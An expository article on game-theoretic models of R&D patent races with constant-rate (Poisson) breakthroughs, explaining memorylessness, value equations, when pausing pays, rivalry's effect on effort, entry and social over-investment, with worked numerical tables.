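# When rivals start, pause and stop work in R&amp;D races with Poisson breakthroughs

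## What it means for breakthroughs to arrive at a constant rate

In a research and development (R&D) race, several rivals pay for research towards the same discovery, and the first to make it takes most or all of the reward, often as a patent. Economists have analysed such races with game theory since the late 1970s. Many of their models assume that breakthroughs come at random, at a rate that depends only on how hard a laboratory is working at that moment. Under this assumption, a year of unsuccessful work neither brings a breakthrough closer nor helps predict how much longer it will take.

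Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, offers the race to sequence the human genome as an example that constant-rate models explain badly. He writes that the company Celera Genomics challenged the Human Genome Project in 1998 to be the first to sequence the genome. The project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and sharply raised its pace during 1999. Celera, which had started as the underdog, completed a draft in 2000 and by his account won.

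Suppose only two laboratories want the same discovery. Each spends money on staff and suppliers only while it works, and each learns immediately if the other succeeds. Each must decide when to work, how hard to work, and when to pause or give up. These decisions depend largely on what a laboratory should conclude from the time it has already spent without success.

### The waiting time

Picture a laboratory that makes n small, independent attempts a year, each with the same chance λ/n of success. The probability that it gets through t years with no success is (1 − λ/n) multiplied by itself nt times. Now let the attempts become ever more frequent and the chance per attempt ever smaller. Sigman (2016), in *Review of the exponential distribution*, shows that this probability settles down to a simple formula:

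P(wait exceeds t) = exp(−λt)

A waiting time that obeys this formula has an exponential distribution. If the laboratory carried on after each success, its successes would form a Poisson process, with independent gaps between them that all follow this same distribution. The arrival rate, or hazard rate, λ is the probability per unit of time of a breakthrough, given that none has yet come. Over a period of length t, the process produces λt breakthroughs on average, and the average wait for the next one is 1/λ.

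The exponential formula has an odd consequence, and one line is enough to prove it. Suppose that s years have passed without a breakthrough. The probability of waiting at least t years more is

P(wait exceeds s + t, given that it exceeds s) = exp(−λ(s + t)) / exp(−λs) = exp(−λt)

The elapsed time s no longer appears, so the remaining wait has the same distribution as the original one, however long the laboratory has already tried. This property is called memorylessness.

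If λ = 0.5 a year, the expected wait is two years, and half of all such projects succeed within about 17 months. The chance of five years without success is exp(−2.5), or roughly 8 percent. A laboratory that has gone five years without success still faces an expected wait of two years and has a 39 percent chance of success in the next twelve months, exactly as on its first day. If the rate is constant and known, five years of failure give its director no reason to think that a breakthrough is overdue or that the idea is hopeless.

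Many waits are not memoryless. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Poisson Processes* contrasts the memoryless case with two other bus services. If a bus comes exactly every 16 minutes, a passenger who has waited 15 minutes will wait at most one more. If the buses often break down, a 15-minute wait can be a sign that the rest of the wait will be very long. Research has similar cases. A chemist who works through a finite list of compounds gets closer to the answer with each failure, because the list gets shorter. A team that doubts whether its project can succeed at all should doubt it more after each year without a breakthrough. Constant-rate models necessarily leave out both effects. Sigman proves that the exponential is the only continuous waiting-time distribution without memory, and Random Services' *The Exponential Distribution* proves that it is also the only one with a constant hazard rate, so assuming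 a constant arrival rate is the same as assuming no memory.

A laboratory's arrival rate depends on how hard it chooses to work, but the relationship between effort and arrival rate stays constant over time. If a laboratory can only work or rest, the rate is λ during work and zero during rest. If it can choose its speed, p denotes its arrival rate at a given moment. The probability of no breakthrough over some coming period is then exp(−P), where P is the speed added up over that period. For a given P, earlier work does not affect this probability. A laboratory that closes for six months and reopens at its old speed loses six months of work, but its chance of a breakthrough in the next month is the same as before it closed.

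Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, builds her model this way. Her firms accumulate knowledge, but a firm's chance of success in the next instant depends only on how fast it is adding to that knowledge. She suggests interpreting the exponential distribution as a state of extreme ignorance, in which every further increment of knowledge is as likely as any other to bring success. Doraszelski relaxes this restriction by making the hazard rate the sum of one term for current effort and another for accumulated knowledge. Setting the knowledge term to zero recovers the memoryless race.

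### Two clocks at once

Suppose two laboratories make breakthroughs independently, at constant rates p and q. The first breakthrough takes longer than t only if neither laboratory has had one by time t, which has probability exp(−pt) × exp(−qt) = exp(−(p + q)t). The wait for the first breakthrough by either laboratory is therefore also exponential, with rate p + q.

As for who makes it, consider a very short interval dt. The laboratory with speed p succeeds in it with probability p dt, its rival with probability q dt, and the chance that both do is negligible. Given that somebody succeeds, the laboratory with speed p is the winner with probability

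p / (p + q)

This fraction is the same in every interval as long as the speeds do not change. The identity of the winner is therefore independent of the date of the breakthrough.

If one laboratory works at a rate of 0.5 breakthroughs a year and the other at 0.25, the first breakthrough comes at a combined rate of 0.75 a year, or after sixteen months on average. The faster laboratory makes it two times in three, and the average wait is the same whichever laboratory wins. If both double their rates, the average wait falls to eight months, but each laboratory's chance of winning stays the same. This may help explain why rivals can spend a great deal for little private advantage.

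Random Services shows that if one clock rings first, the time left on the other still has its original exponential distribution. A laboratory whose rival has just succeeded therefore has the same expected wait for its own breakthrough as it had at the start. Whether continuing is worth the money depends on what the laboratory can still win.

The assumption that the two teams' breakthroughs arrive independently can fail. If both teams follow the same approach, the same obstacle may hold them both up, and one team's failure would then be evidence about the other's prospects.

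### What a place in the race is worth

To decide whether to work, a laboratory must compare the cost of research with the value of still being in the race. Let W be the prize, c(p) the flow cost of working at speed p, and r the discount rate, the annual rate at which delay reduces the value of money. Let V be the laboratory's expected payoff from now on. Suppose that the laboratory cares only about expected money and that the loser gets nothing.

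Over a short interval dt the laboratory pays c(p) dt. With probability p dt it wins W. With probability q dt the rival wins, and the laboratory's place in the race becomes worthless. Otherwise it finds itself where it started, holding something worth V but a moment later, which discounting shrinks by the factor 1 − r dt. Leaving out terms in dt squared, this gives

V = −c(p) dt + pW dt + (1 − r dt − p dt − q dt)V

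V cancels from both sides. Dividing what is left by dt and rearranging produces the value equation:

rV = −c(p) + p(W − V) − qV

Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, read this equation as valuing an asset. The left side is the return an owner would require on an asset worth V. The right side combines the asset's "dividends", which are negative because research costs money, with the expected capital gain from winning and the expected capital loss from being beaten. The gain is W − V rather than W because a laboratory that wins gives up its place in the race.

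Solving for V gives

V = (pW − c(p)) / (r + p + q)

Suppose the prize is 100 million dollars, the discount rate is 5 percent, and the laboratory works at a speed of 0.5 a year, at a cost of 10 million dollars a year. With no rival, its position is worth about 73 million. A rival working at the same speed cuts that to about 38 million. The rival's speed enters only the denominator of the value formula, so if the laboratory's own speed is fixed, a rival can reduce the value of the race but can't turn a profitable project into a losing one. Money already spent and years already gone don't enter the formula.

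The same equation covers more complex races with small changes. If a breakthrough completes only one stage of a project, the value of the laboratory's new position replaces W, and a rival's success changes the laboratory's value to that of another position instead of zero. If there is a deadline, V also changes as the date approaches, and the right side gains a term for that change.

### What the players may react to

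The value equation takes the rival's speed q as given, but the rival is solving the same problem. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best reply to the other. In a contest that unfolds over time, this definition admits too many pairs, including some that rely on threats no one would carry out when the moment came. Game theorists therefore usually require subgame perfection, which means the strategies must remain best replies to each other after every possible course of events.

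Two laboratories could still both work slowly, on the understanding that if either one speeds up, both will work at full speed from then on. Each would then care about past speed only because the other did. A Markov perfect equilibrium rules this out. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, define a Markov strategy as one that depends only on the payoff-relevant part of the past, meaning the part that affects what players can do or gain from now on. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in such strategies.

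Maskin and Tirole defend the restriction partly on practical grounds, since it often cuts a large number of equilibria down to a few, and partly on principle. Markov strategies are the simplest that are consistent with rational play, and they fit the idea that "bygones are bygones". Maskin and Tirole also discuss an objection from the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein. Suppose that a bargainer whose strategy is to demand half of the surplus has demanded 60 percent for 17 rounds in a row. If strategies ignore history, the other side must still expect a demand for half, which is a strange way to treat evidence. They reply that the example really describes players who are unsure of each other's preferences, and that the right equilibrium concept for such games lets beliefs change with behaviour. The reply seems fair for a race in which both sides can see everything important. But when a rival's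 progress is hidden, beliefs about that progress become part of the position.

In a memoryless race, little of the past affects future payoffs. Past spending does not change the arrival rate, and the time a firm has already searched does not change how much longer it should expect to wait. The same holds for its rival, so neither firm gains by tracking how hard the other has worked. Completed stages do matter, because they determine what the next breakthrough is worth. The date matters if there is a deadline, because it determines how much time is left. Grossman and Shapiro can therefore describe every moment of their two-stage race by one of three situations: neither firm has finished the first stage, one has, or both have. This requires each firm to see immediately when the other finishes, and they point out that if observation were delayed, both firms would continually revise their beliefs.

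In Reinganum's model, each firm's equilibrium strategy depends only on the date, even though she allows it to depend on every firm's accumulated knowledge as well. She warns that the result will not carry over to other distributions. Commitment therefore has no value in her race. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) note that firms which fix all their spending in advance behave just like firms which can revise it every day. This is because the only news that could change a firm's plans is a success, which ends the race.

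### Where the models came from

Earlier work mostly treated a firm's rivals as part of its environment, with no reactions of their own, according to Castañeda's (1993) survey, *Market Structure and Innovation*. Loury (1979), in a paper of the same title, modeled the rivals as players in a game. Each firm in his model makes a single investment at the start, which gives it an exponentially distributed completion date, and then has no more decisions to make. Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reformulation under the same title, had firms pay a running cost until one succeeds, which reversed Loury's finding on how rivalry affects each firm's spending. The expected payoff in their model is the formula for V above, less a fixed cost of entry. Reinganum let firms choose a whole path of effort over time in *Dynamic games of innovation* (1981) and again in a 1982 paper.

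Fudenberg and colleagues objected that contests of this sort are hardly races, because no firm can ever pull ahead. They divided the project into stages, but firms in their model could not vary the intensity of their research. Grossman and Shapiro (1987) and Harris and Vickers, in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), modeled staged races in which effort could rise and fall with a player's position. Doraszelski points out that within a single stage, how long a firm has been working still doesn't affect how hard it works.

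## Continuous and intermittent work compared

In a memoryless project, a laboratory faces the same decision today as it did yesterday, so a plan that alternates between work and rest needs special justification. The simplest case is a laboratory with no rival, which needs one breakthrough to win a prize W. It can only work or rest. Work costs c a year and produces a breakthrough at rate λ, while rest costs and produces nothing.

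### The work-or-never rule

Over a short interval dt, work costs c dt and wins the prize with probability λ dt. If the laboratory had only this one interval, it would work whenever λW exceeded c. But success also ends a project that was already worth V, so the laboratory should work now only if

λ(W − V) ≥ c

This looks like a stricter test. Chen and Liu (2024) derive a version of it in *Chasing Contests* for a contestant who is one breakthrough away from winning. In their version, the expected reward has to cover both the running cost c and λV, which they treat as an opportunity cost.

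Could the opportunity cost ever make it worth waiting? Take a laboratory that works until it succeeds. With p = λ and no rival, the value formula gives V = (λW − c)/(r + λ). Putting this into the test gives

λ(W − V) − c = r(λW − c)/(r + λ) = rV

The surplus from working now is positive whenever λW exceeds c. The opportunity cost reduces the surplus but never changes its sign. If λW is below c, work loses money on average and the laboratory should never start. The condition for working can also be written W > c/λ, where c/λ is the expected cost of research, since a breakthrough takes 1/λ years of work on average and each year costs c.

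Elapsed time doesn't enter the condition, so if starting was right, continuing is right after any run of failures. Suppose the prize is 10 million dollars, the arrival rate is 0.5 a year, work costs 2 million a year and the discount rate is 10 percent. Then λW is 5 million a year, well above the cost, and the project is worth 5 million. There is a chance of about 0.7 percent that the laboratory works for ten years without success and spends 20 million, twice the prize. Even then, the project is still worth 5 million, and closing down would forfeit that value. This conclusion depends on the director being certain of λ, which is hard to expect after ten years without success.

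If the same laboratory works every other week, its average arrival rate falls to 0.25 and its average cost to 1 million a year, so its value is (2.5 − 1)/(0.1 + 0.25), or about 4.3 million. The expected research cost, before discounting, is 4 million under either plan. Intermittent work is worth less only because the prize takes four years on average to arrive instead of two.

The same figure applies to a laboratory that works steadily at half strength, if that halves both its cost and its arrival rate. Chen and Liu note that when payoffs are linear in effort, as they are here, contestants who can choose any level of effort still choose either none or full effort.

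For a laboratory that works a fraction s of the time, the value is s(λW − c)/(r + sλ), which rises with s as long as r is positive. If r is zero, s cancels and the value is W − c/λ, or 6 million in the example. Pausing therefore does not reduce the value when there is no discounting, deadline or rival.

### What a pause costs

If a laboratory closes for a time s and then works without interruption, the project is worth V when work resumes. Discounting reduces its value at the time of closure to V exp(−rs). In the example, V is 5 million, and closing for a year reduces the value by 9.5 percent, or about 475,000.

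A rival makes pauses much more expensive. If the rival keeps working at speed q, the race is still open after the pause with probability exp(−qs), so the pause multiplies the laboratory's value by

exp(−(r + q)s)

The rival's speed has the same effect as a higher discount rate. The position of the laboratory with the 100-million-dollar prize was worth about 73 million with no rival and 38 million against an equally fast one. A six-month closure costs the laboratory 2.5 percent of that value, or about 1.8 million, if it has no rival, and 24 percent, or about 9 million, if it has one. The extra loss comes from the chance that the rival will take the prize during the closure.

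Deadlines make pauses costly for another reason. Suppose a breakthrough after date T earns nothing, and set the discount rate to zero. Let S be the total time the laboratory will work before T if no success comes. It succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−λS). Its expected time at work is that probability divided by λ, because each year of work produces λ successes on average. Subtracting the expected cost from the expected prize gives

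V = (W − c/λ)(1 − exp(−λS))

Only total working time appears in this formula. With W = 10, c = 3, λ = 1 and a deadline in three years, working throughout is worth 6.65. Working for two years is worth 6.05, whether the laboratory takes the year off at the start, in the middle or at the end. The year off lowers the value by 0.60 because the laboratory can't make up the lost time before the deadline.

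When the laboratory has a rival, it matters which years it works. Suppose the rival works throughout at rate 1 and the whole prize goes to whoever succeeds first. While the race is open, the laboratory's work brings in an expected λW − c = 7 a year. The combined arrival rate is 2 while both work, so two years of work from the start are worth 7 × (1 − exp(−4))/2, or 3.44. If the laboratory rests for the first year, the race is still open afterward with probability exp(−1), about 37 percent, so the plan to work the remaining two years is worth only 1.26 at the start.

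| Years worked | Value with no rival | Value against a rival at rate 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 6.65 | 3.49 |
| First two | 6.05 | 3.44 |
| First and third | 6.05 | 3.18 |
| Last two | 6.05 | 1.26 |

After two years of work by both sides, there is a 98 percent probability that the race is over, so skipping the third year barely reduces the project's value. Skipping the first year reduces it by nearly two-thirds. These figures are for a rival that does not react to the pause. A reaction could make the loss larger or smaller.

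### Steady effort against bursts

So far the laboratory has had only one working speed, but now it can choose any speed p at a flow cost c(p). Economists usually assume that this cost is convex, meaning that each further unit of speed costs more than the one before. Grossman and Shapiro justify the assumption on the grounds that promising ideas and talented researchers are in limited supply.

Convex costs favour steady work. If speed p costs p² a year, a laboratory that works steadily at speed 1 pays 1 a year. If it alternates rapidly between equal spells of speed 2 and rest, breakthroughs arrive at the same average rate, but it pays 2 a year on average.

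A fixed running cost seems to reverse this. Suppose an open laboratory pays 1 a year for rent and administration on top of p², and a closed one pays nothing. Steady work at speed 0.5 costs 1.25 a year. Working at speed 1 for half the time gives the same average arrival rate and costs 1.00 a year. On these numbers, a laboratory would do better to alternate short campaigns with closures.

This is because speed 0.5 uses the premises inefficiently. The cost per unit of arrival rate is c(p)/p, which here equals 1/p + p and reaches its minimum of 2 at speed 1. Let p\* be the speed that minimises this average cost, and let a be the minimum. A breakthrough at speed p takes 1/p years on average, so a is also the laboratory's lowest possible expected cost of a breakthrough. Grossman and Shapiro show that a firm one breakthrough from the prize stays active only if W exceeds a, which generalises the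 condition W > c/λ.

Bursts save money only for a laboratory that wants an average speed below p\*. To see whether any laboratory does, return to the value equation with a rival at speed q, and write it as

(r + q)V = p(W − V) − c(p)

At the best speed, the cost of a little more speed just equals what it brings in, so c′(p) = W − V, where c′(p) is the marginal cost of speed. Substituting this gives

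(r + q)V = p c′(p) − c(p)

The right side is zero at p\*, because marginal and average cost are equal where average cost is lowest. With convex costs, the right side rises with speed. The left side is positive if the laboratory's position has positive value and either r or q is positive. The laboratory must therefore be working faster than p\*, in the range where bursts cost more than steady work. *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) reports the same result for a firm without rivals: its effort stays at the level that minimizes average cost if there is no discounting, and is always higher if there is.

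A laboratory that delays a valuable project either forgoes interest on the project's value or risks losing to a rival. Finishing sooner is therefore worth a higher cost per breakthrough. The table is based on the cost function above, a prize of 10, a discount rate of 10 percent and no rival.

| Plan | Average speed | Average cost per year | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 6.25 |
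| Half the time at 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 6.67 |
| Steady at 1 (minimal average cost) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 7.27 |
| Steady at 1.32 (the best speed) | 1.32 | 2.74 | 7.36 |
| Half the time at 2.64 | 1.32 | 3.97 | 6.49 |

Working at speed 1 half the time is better than working steadily at speed 0.5, but a laboratory that can afford those bursts does even better by working at speed 1 without stopping.

If r and q are both zero, the left side of the equation is zero and the laboratory works at exactly p\*. Its value is W − a, or 8 in the example. Working at that speed continuously or in bursts then gives equal results, although even a small cost of closing and reopening would make continuous work better. Without the fixed running cost, p\* would not exist, because the cost per breakthrough would keep falling as the laboratory slowed down. Grossman and Shapiro note that in that case spending shrinks towards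 zero as the discount rate does.

Cost curves can also be irregular because a small team may achieve almost nothing until it reaches some critical size. Hobson and Zeng (2019), in *Constrained Optimal Stopping, Liquidity and Effort*, analyse this kind of cost for an asset owner who pays to make potential buyers arrive faster in a Poisson process. They prove that the owner does equally well if the actual cost curve is replaced by its largest convex minorant, the highest convex curve that never rises above it. The owner needs to use only the speeds at which the two curves touch.

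The same reasoning applies to research. Where the convex curve departs from the actual one, it follows a straight line, and a laboratory could reach the points on that line by alternating between the speeds at its two ends. The benefit of speed, p(W − V), is also linear in p, so the net gain along the line is either greatest at one end or the same throughout. Alternating can therefore at best match staying at the better of the two speeds.

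Hobson and Zeng's theorem requires costs to rise more than proportionally with speed once speed is high enough. They also show that if diminishing returns never set in, the owner waits for a good price and then buys as high an arrival rate as possible, which in the limit amounts to an immediate sale for a fixed fee. The case for extreme bursts therefore rests on an implausible picture of research, in which a laboratory could buy its discovery almost immediately.

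### A project with several stages

Most projects need more than one breakthrough. Grossman and Shapiro's single-firm programme consists of n equally difficult tasks, which the firm must complete in order, and only the last one earns the prize. The solution starts from the end. At the last task the firm is in the position already analysed, with W as its reward. The value of reaching that position then serves as the reward for the task before, and so on back to the start. If Vᵢ is the value of being ready to begin task i, then

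Vᵢ = the maximum over p of (pVᵢ₊₁ − c(p)) / (r + p)

A larger reward calls for a higher speed. Each completed task brings the firm to one with a larger reward, so effort goes up in steps and stays level in between. Failure to finish a task, as Grossman and Shapiro put it, leaves the researcher "in the same position as he was yesterday". Applying the formula to the cost function, prize and discount rate of the last table gives these figures:

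| Tasks left | Best speed | Value of the project | Gain from the next breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.61 | 2.06 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 2.67 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 4.92 | 2.44 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 7.36 | 2.64 |

The gain from a breakthrough also increases from one task to the next, although the tasks are equally hard. A project with five tasks would not be worth starting, because the first breakthrough would put the firm in a position worth only 0.61, while the minimal average cost of a breakthrough is 2. A firm that starts never has a reason to quit, because its position only improves.

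Effort rises because of discounting. The firm spends money on the first task long before it receives the prize, so it has less to gain from hurrying. With no rival, the speed equation reduces to rV = p c′(p) − c(p), which ties effort directly to the project's current value. If r is zero, the firm works at p\* on every task.

Grossman and Shapiro find a similar pattern when progress is certain and the firm knows how much work remains. Spending then rises smoothly until completion, and a pause would reduce the programme's value by delaying it. They also explain why Reinganum found rising effort with a constant hazard rate and no stages. In her model the prize vanishes at a fixed date, and effort would be constant without that deadline.

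*Optimal Project Management* (Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka, 2026) models progress that drifts upward with effort but also fluctuates at random, instead of arriving in discrete breakthroughs. If the manager can observe effort, the best plan again has effort rising with progress, and on average effort grows over time at the discount rate. Because progress can also be lost, effort falls after a setback, and the manager abandons the project if it slips too far from its target. A Poisson project has no setbacks, so a firm that knows its arrival rate does not have this reason to slow down or quit.

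Lichtenberg (1988), in *IR&D Project Data and Theories of R&D Investment*, tested the prediction that effort rises over the life of a project, using data on research projects that American defence contractors had reported to the Defense Department. For each continuing project, he divided the staff time planned for the next year by the yearly average so far. The mean ratio was 1.30 after he dropped ratios above 4, which made up about a tenth of the sample. This agrees with the theory but supports it fairly weakly. Contractors' plans exceeded their actual effort by about 14 percent on average, which accounts for roughly half of the excess over 1. A project that started slowly and then ran at a constant level would also show a ratio above 1. Lichtenberg had expected flatter effort in basic research, where a project's difficulty is harder to predict, but the ratio there was almost the same as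 in development.

His data on completed projects bear on the assumption of a constant arrival rate. The chance that a project still running would soon finish rose with its age and then fell, peaking after about a year and a half for development projects. A single task with a constant rate can't produce this pattern, but a set of projects with constant rates within each stage could. Projects with several stages rarely finish early, which would explain the rise, and hard projects make up a growing share of those still running, which would explain the fall.

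### Conditions that can justify a pause

Pausing can be rational when one of the assumptions above does not hold. *Valuing Managerial Flexibility in Technology R&D* (Siddiqui, 2012) shows that if the price of the final product fluctuates and stopping is free, a firm may suspend research when the price is below some threshold and resume when it is above. In a rivalry that continues after each success, a firm with a technological edge may stop until its rival narrows the gap. *On the Reswitching and Convergence Properties of Research & Development Rivalry* confirms this result from an earlier model under a different assumption about payoffs. A researcher who gives extra weight to immediate costs may put off starting until a deadline is near, like the leader in Chen and Liu's contest. When the difficulty of a problem is unknown, it can be worth setting one approach aside to work on another,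 as in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026). If knowledge from past effort can still produce a breakthrough, as in Doraszelski's model, a firm may ease off while it waits for results.

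## Racing for a single breakthrough

In the earlier comparisons of steady work with pauses, the firm had either no rival or one with a fixed speed. In Lee and Wilde's 1980 race, the rival also chooses its speed. The two identical firms each pay a running cost c(p) until one of them wins W.

### Why a faster rival makes a firm work harder

As before, the firm's best speed p satisfies

c′(p) = W − V

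The rival's speed q affects this choice only through V = (pW − c(p)) / (r + p + q), the value of the firm's place in the race. A lone firm that fails today can succeed tomorrow and loses only a little interest, but a firm with a fast rival may find that the prize has gone. A faster rival therefore lowers V, so the firm gives up less by winning and will pay more for speed. Grossman and Shapiro call this an upward-sloping reaction curve and show that it occurs whenever a rival's success would reduce the firm's expected payoff.

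Take c(p) = p²/2, W = 1 and r = 0.1. Marginal cost is then simply p, so V = 1 − p. Putting this into the value formula gives the firm's best reply to any rival speed:

p = √((r + q)² + 2(r + q)) − (r + q)

A lone firm (q = 0) works at speed 0.36. If a rival enters at that speed, the firm's best reply is 0.60. The rival's best reply to 0.60 is 0.68, and the best reply to that is 0.69. The replies converge on 0.70, where each firm's speed is the best reply to the other's. Because V never falls below zero, no firm would choose a speed above 1, the speed at which another unit of speed costs as much as the whole prize.

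Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, derives the equilibrium for any number of firms n with this cost function:

(n − ½)p² − ((n − 1)W − r)p − rW = 0

The positive solution is 0.36 for one firm and 0.70 for each of two. In equilibrium, the two firms work at the same speed. If one were faster, the condition c′(p) = W − V would require its position to be less valuable than its rival's. But its position would be more valuable, because it faces the slower rival and could do better than that rival by matching the rival's speed.

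Both firms work at a constant speed until one of them wins. If a year passes without a breakthrough, the remaining race is what Vickers calls a "replica" of the original. He also shows that in Reinganum's race with a final date, the firms' speed approaches the same constant as that date moves further into the future, provided that they discount the prize in the same way as their costs. As long as W exceeds the minimal average cost a, both firms start immediately, and neither pauses or quits.

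The reaction curve also affects how much a firm would lose by pausing. If a firm could publicly commit to closing for six months, its rival would slow down at first, because it would be at less risk of being beaten, and return to 0.70 by the time the firm reopened. The firm would then lose less than if the rival had kept going at full speed. Without a commitment, the rival would expect the firm back at any moment and have no reason to slow down.

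### What the race costs the two firms

Now suppose that the two firms agree to maximise their combined profit. When one of them succeeds, the pair gives up two places in the race instead of one, so the condition for the best speed becomes

c′(p) = W − 2V

With the same cost function this reduces to p² + rp − rW = 0, and each firm works at 0.27.

| | Speed of each firm | Average wait (years) | Discounted prize | Discounted cost, all firms | Combined value |
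|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm alone | 0.36 | 2.8 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Two firms maximising joint profit | 0.27 | 1.9 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Two rivals | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

A second laboratory is useful because costs are convex, so two teams working at moderate speed cost less than one working fast. The two rivals get the prize about 14 months sooner than the partners, which raises its discounted value by 0.09, but they spend 0.21 more. Rivalry therefore more than cancels the benefit of the second laboratory, and the two rivals together are worth slightly less than one firm with a single laboratory.

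### A lump sum against a running cost

Loury had reached a different conclusion a year before Lee and Wilde: the more rivals a firm has, the less it invests. The models differ in when the firm pays. Loury's firm pays c(p) once, at the outset, and its payoff is

pW / (r + p + q) − c(p)

Its best speed satisfies

c′(p) = (r + q)W / (r + p + q)²

For comparison, the condition for a firm with running costs can be written in the same form:

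c′(p) = ((r + q)W + c(p)) / (r + p + q)

As the rival becomes very fast, the right side of Loury's condition falls towards zero, while the right side of Lee and Wilde's rises towards W. In both races, a fast rival makes any given speed less likely to win the prize. Loury's firm pays in full before it learns how long the race will last, so the cost of speed stays the same. In Lee and Wilde's race the firm stops paying when somebody wins, so a fast rival also lowers the expected cost of going faster.

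Vickers points out that Loury's payoff has the same form as the profit of a firm selling p units in a market where the price is W/(r + X) and X is the total quantity sold by all firms. Faster rivals lower the "price" a firm gets for each unit of its own speed. Firms in such a market usually cut output when their rivals expand.

The table uses the same cost function, prize and discount rate for both models. But the cost p²/2 is an annual rate in Lee and Wilde's model and a single payment in Loury's, so the figures are best compared down the columns.

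| Number of firms | Speed, running cost | Expected total spending per firm, running cost | Speed, lump sum | Spending per firm, lump sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.08 |

In Loury's model, the decline in each firm's investment begins only after the second firm has entered. An increase in the rival's arrival rate, q, discourages a firm from investing if the firm's own arrival rate is below r + q, where r is the discount rate. This always holds between equal firms. But a patient firm with no rival can have an arrival rate above r, and a first competitor then makes it invest more.

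The spending columns show that, with running costs, each firm spends faster but for a shorter time when it has more rivals, and its expected total spending (before discounting) falls. Citing Reinganum on this point, Vickers argues that the common description of the two results as opposites compares unlike things. Each firm's total spending over the whole race might fall with competition in both models, and in both the breakthrough comes sooner when there are more firms.

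Real laboratories have both upfront and ongoing costs. Vickers sketches a model in which a firm buys equipment at the start and pays researchers until the race ends. With some simplifying assumptions, he finds that extra rivals either raise spending on both equipment and researchers or lower spending on both. The effect in a particular industry would therefore depend on its technology, including how much of the cost a firm can still save when a rival wins.

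### Entry

If firms paid only running costs, new firms would keep joining, because rivals can't make a profitable project unprofitable. Lee and Wilde therefore add a fixed cost that each firm pays on entry. Once paid, this cost has no effect on the firm's speed.

Suppose entry costs 0.1 in the running example. Five firms enter, because each firm's position is then worth 0.108, while a sixth entrant would lower that value to 0.089. The five firms find the breakthrough in less than three months on average, and their combined profit after entry costs is 0.04. A single laboratory would take nearly three years and earn 0.54. Even two laboratories that coordinated their speeds would earn slightly less.

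Free entry also affects how efficiently each firm works. Loury found that if research has increasing returns at first, so that very small teams achieve little for their money, entry leaves every firm below the size at which the cost per unit of speed is lowest. He called this excess capacity. Lee and Wilde found that with running costs, each firm instead works faster than the speed at which that unit cost is lowest. They agreed with Loury that, for a given number of firms, each invests more than is socially optimal, and that free entry brings in too many firms where there are increasing returns at first.

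Loury's firms can invest too much and also be too small, because there are too many of them. A planner who had to keep them all would make each one even smaller, but one who could close laboratories would keep fewer and run each at the efficient size.

In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980), Dasgupta and Stiglitz also had firms pay at the outset. According to Vickers, they assumed that each firm ignores its own effect on the combined speed of research, as a small farmer ignores his effect on the price of wheat. Free entry then leads every laboratory to work at the speed with the lowest cost, as a planner would want. However, there are too many laboratories if the prize equals the discovery's value to society, and there can be too few if the prize is much smaller. Dasgupta and Stiglitz conclude that competition in research increases innovation, possibly beyond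 the social optimum, and that firms may work too fast while taking too few risks.

### When the race is too fast for society

If the winner's prize equals the full social value of the discovery, the two firms' joint profit is also society's net gain, so comparing 0.70 with 0.27 shows how the race affects society. Each firm counts the whole prize as its reward for a breakthrough and ignores the rival's loss. Moscarini and Squintani (2007) report in *Competitive Experimentation with Private Information* that the literature consistently finds too much research under this condition.

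The condition often fails. A patent holder can at best earn monopoly profits, which are less than the total benefit to users, and rivals can often imitate a patented product legally. Later inventors build on the discovery without fully compensating the original inventor. Moscarini and Squintani cite a 1977 estimate by Edwin Mansfield and colleagues that the social return to innovations may be twice the private return. They propose another cause, secrecy, which can lead firms with discouraging private information to give up too early.

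In the example, the race is slow enough to need encouragement only if the social value of the breakthrough, S, is more than 5.5 times the prize. A planner running both laboratories would choose the speed p that solves p² + rp = rS. If S is twice the prize, that speed is 0.40, still well below the rivals' 0.70.

The margin is this large because the race is short. If the prize is 0.2 instead of 1, with the same costs and discount rate, the two rivals take more than three years on average, and the break-even ratio falls to just under 2. Mansfield's estimate would then be high enough to reverse the conclusion, if it carries over to values in this way. Over-investment is most likely when rivals are close to a valuable discovery that one of them would soon make anyway.

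Imitation can reverse the result in another way. Suppose that the losing firm can copy the discovery and collects L. The value equation becomes

rV = −c(p) + p(W − V) + q(L − V)

A rival's success now hurts the firm only if V is greater than L. If L is greater than V, a faster rival helps the firm, and the firm responds by slowing down. Two partners would set c′(p) = W + L − 2V, while each rival sets c′(p) = W − V. If the firms' payoffs make up the whole social value, the race is therefore too fast when V exceeds L and too slow when L exceeds V. Whether V exceeds L also determines whether reaction curves slope up or down.

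In the example, the switch comes at L = 0.64, the value of the project to a firm with no rival. At L = 0.5 the rivals work at 0.42, above the 0.34 that would be best for the pair, and at L = 0.9 they work at 0.26, below the best level of 0.39. Reinganum also found that a larger reward for imitators reduces effort in her race with a final date. Adding rivals may then reduce effort as well, although it always raises effort when patents are perfect.

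The calculations so far also assume that the laboratories' luck is independent. Vickers relaxes this assumption with a parameter that runs from no correlation to complete correlation. At the halfway point, two equally fast laboratories make the discovery only 1.41 times as quickly as one, instead of twice as quickly, because they partly duplicate each other's work. As correlation rises, free entry supports fewer firms, but each works harder because a small lead in effort has more effect on who wins. With a fixed number of firms, higher correlation can either raise or lower effort.

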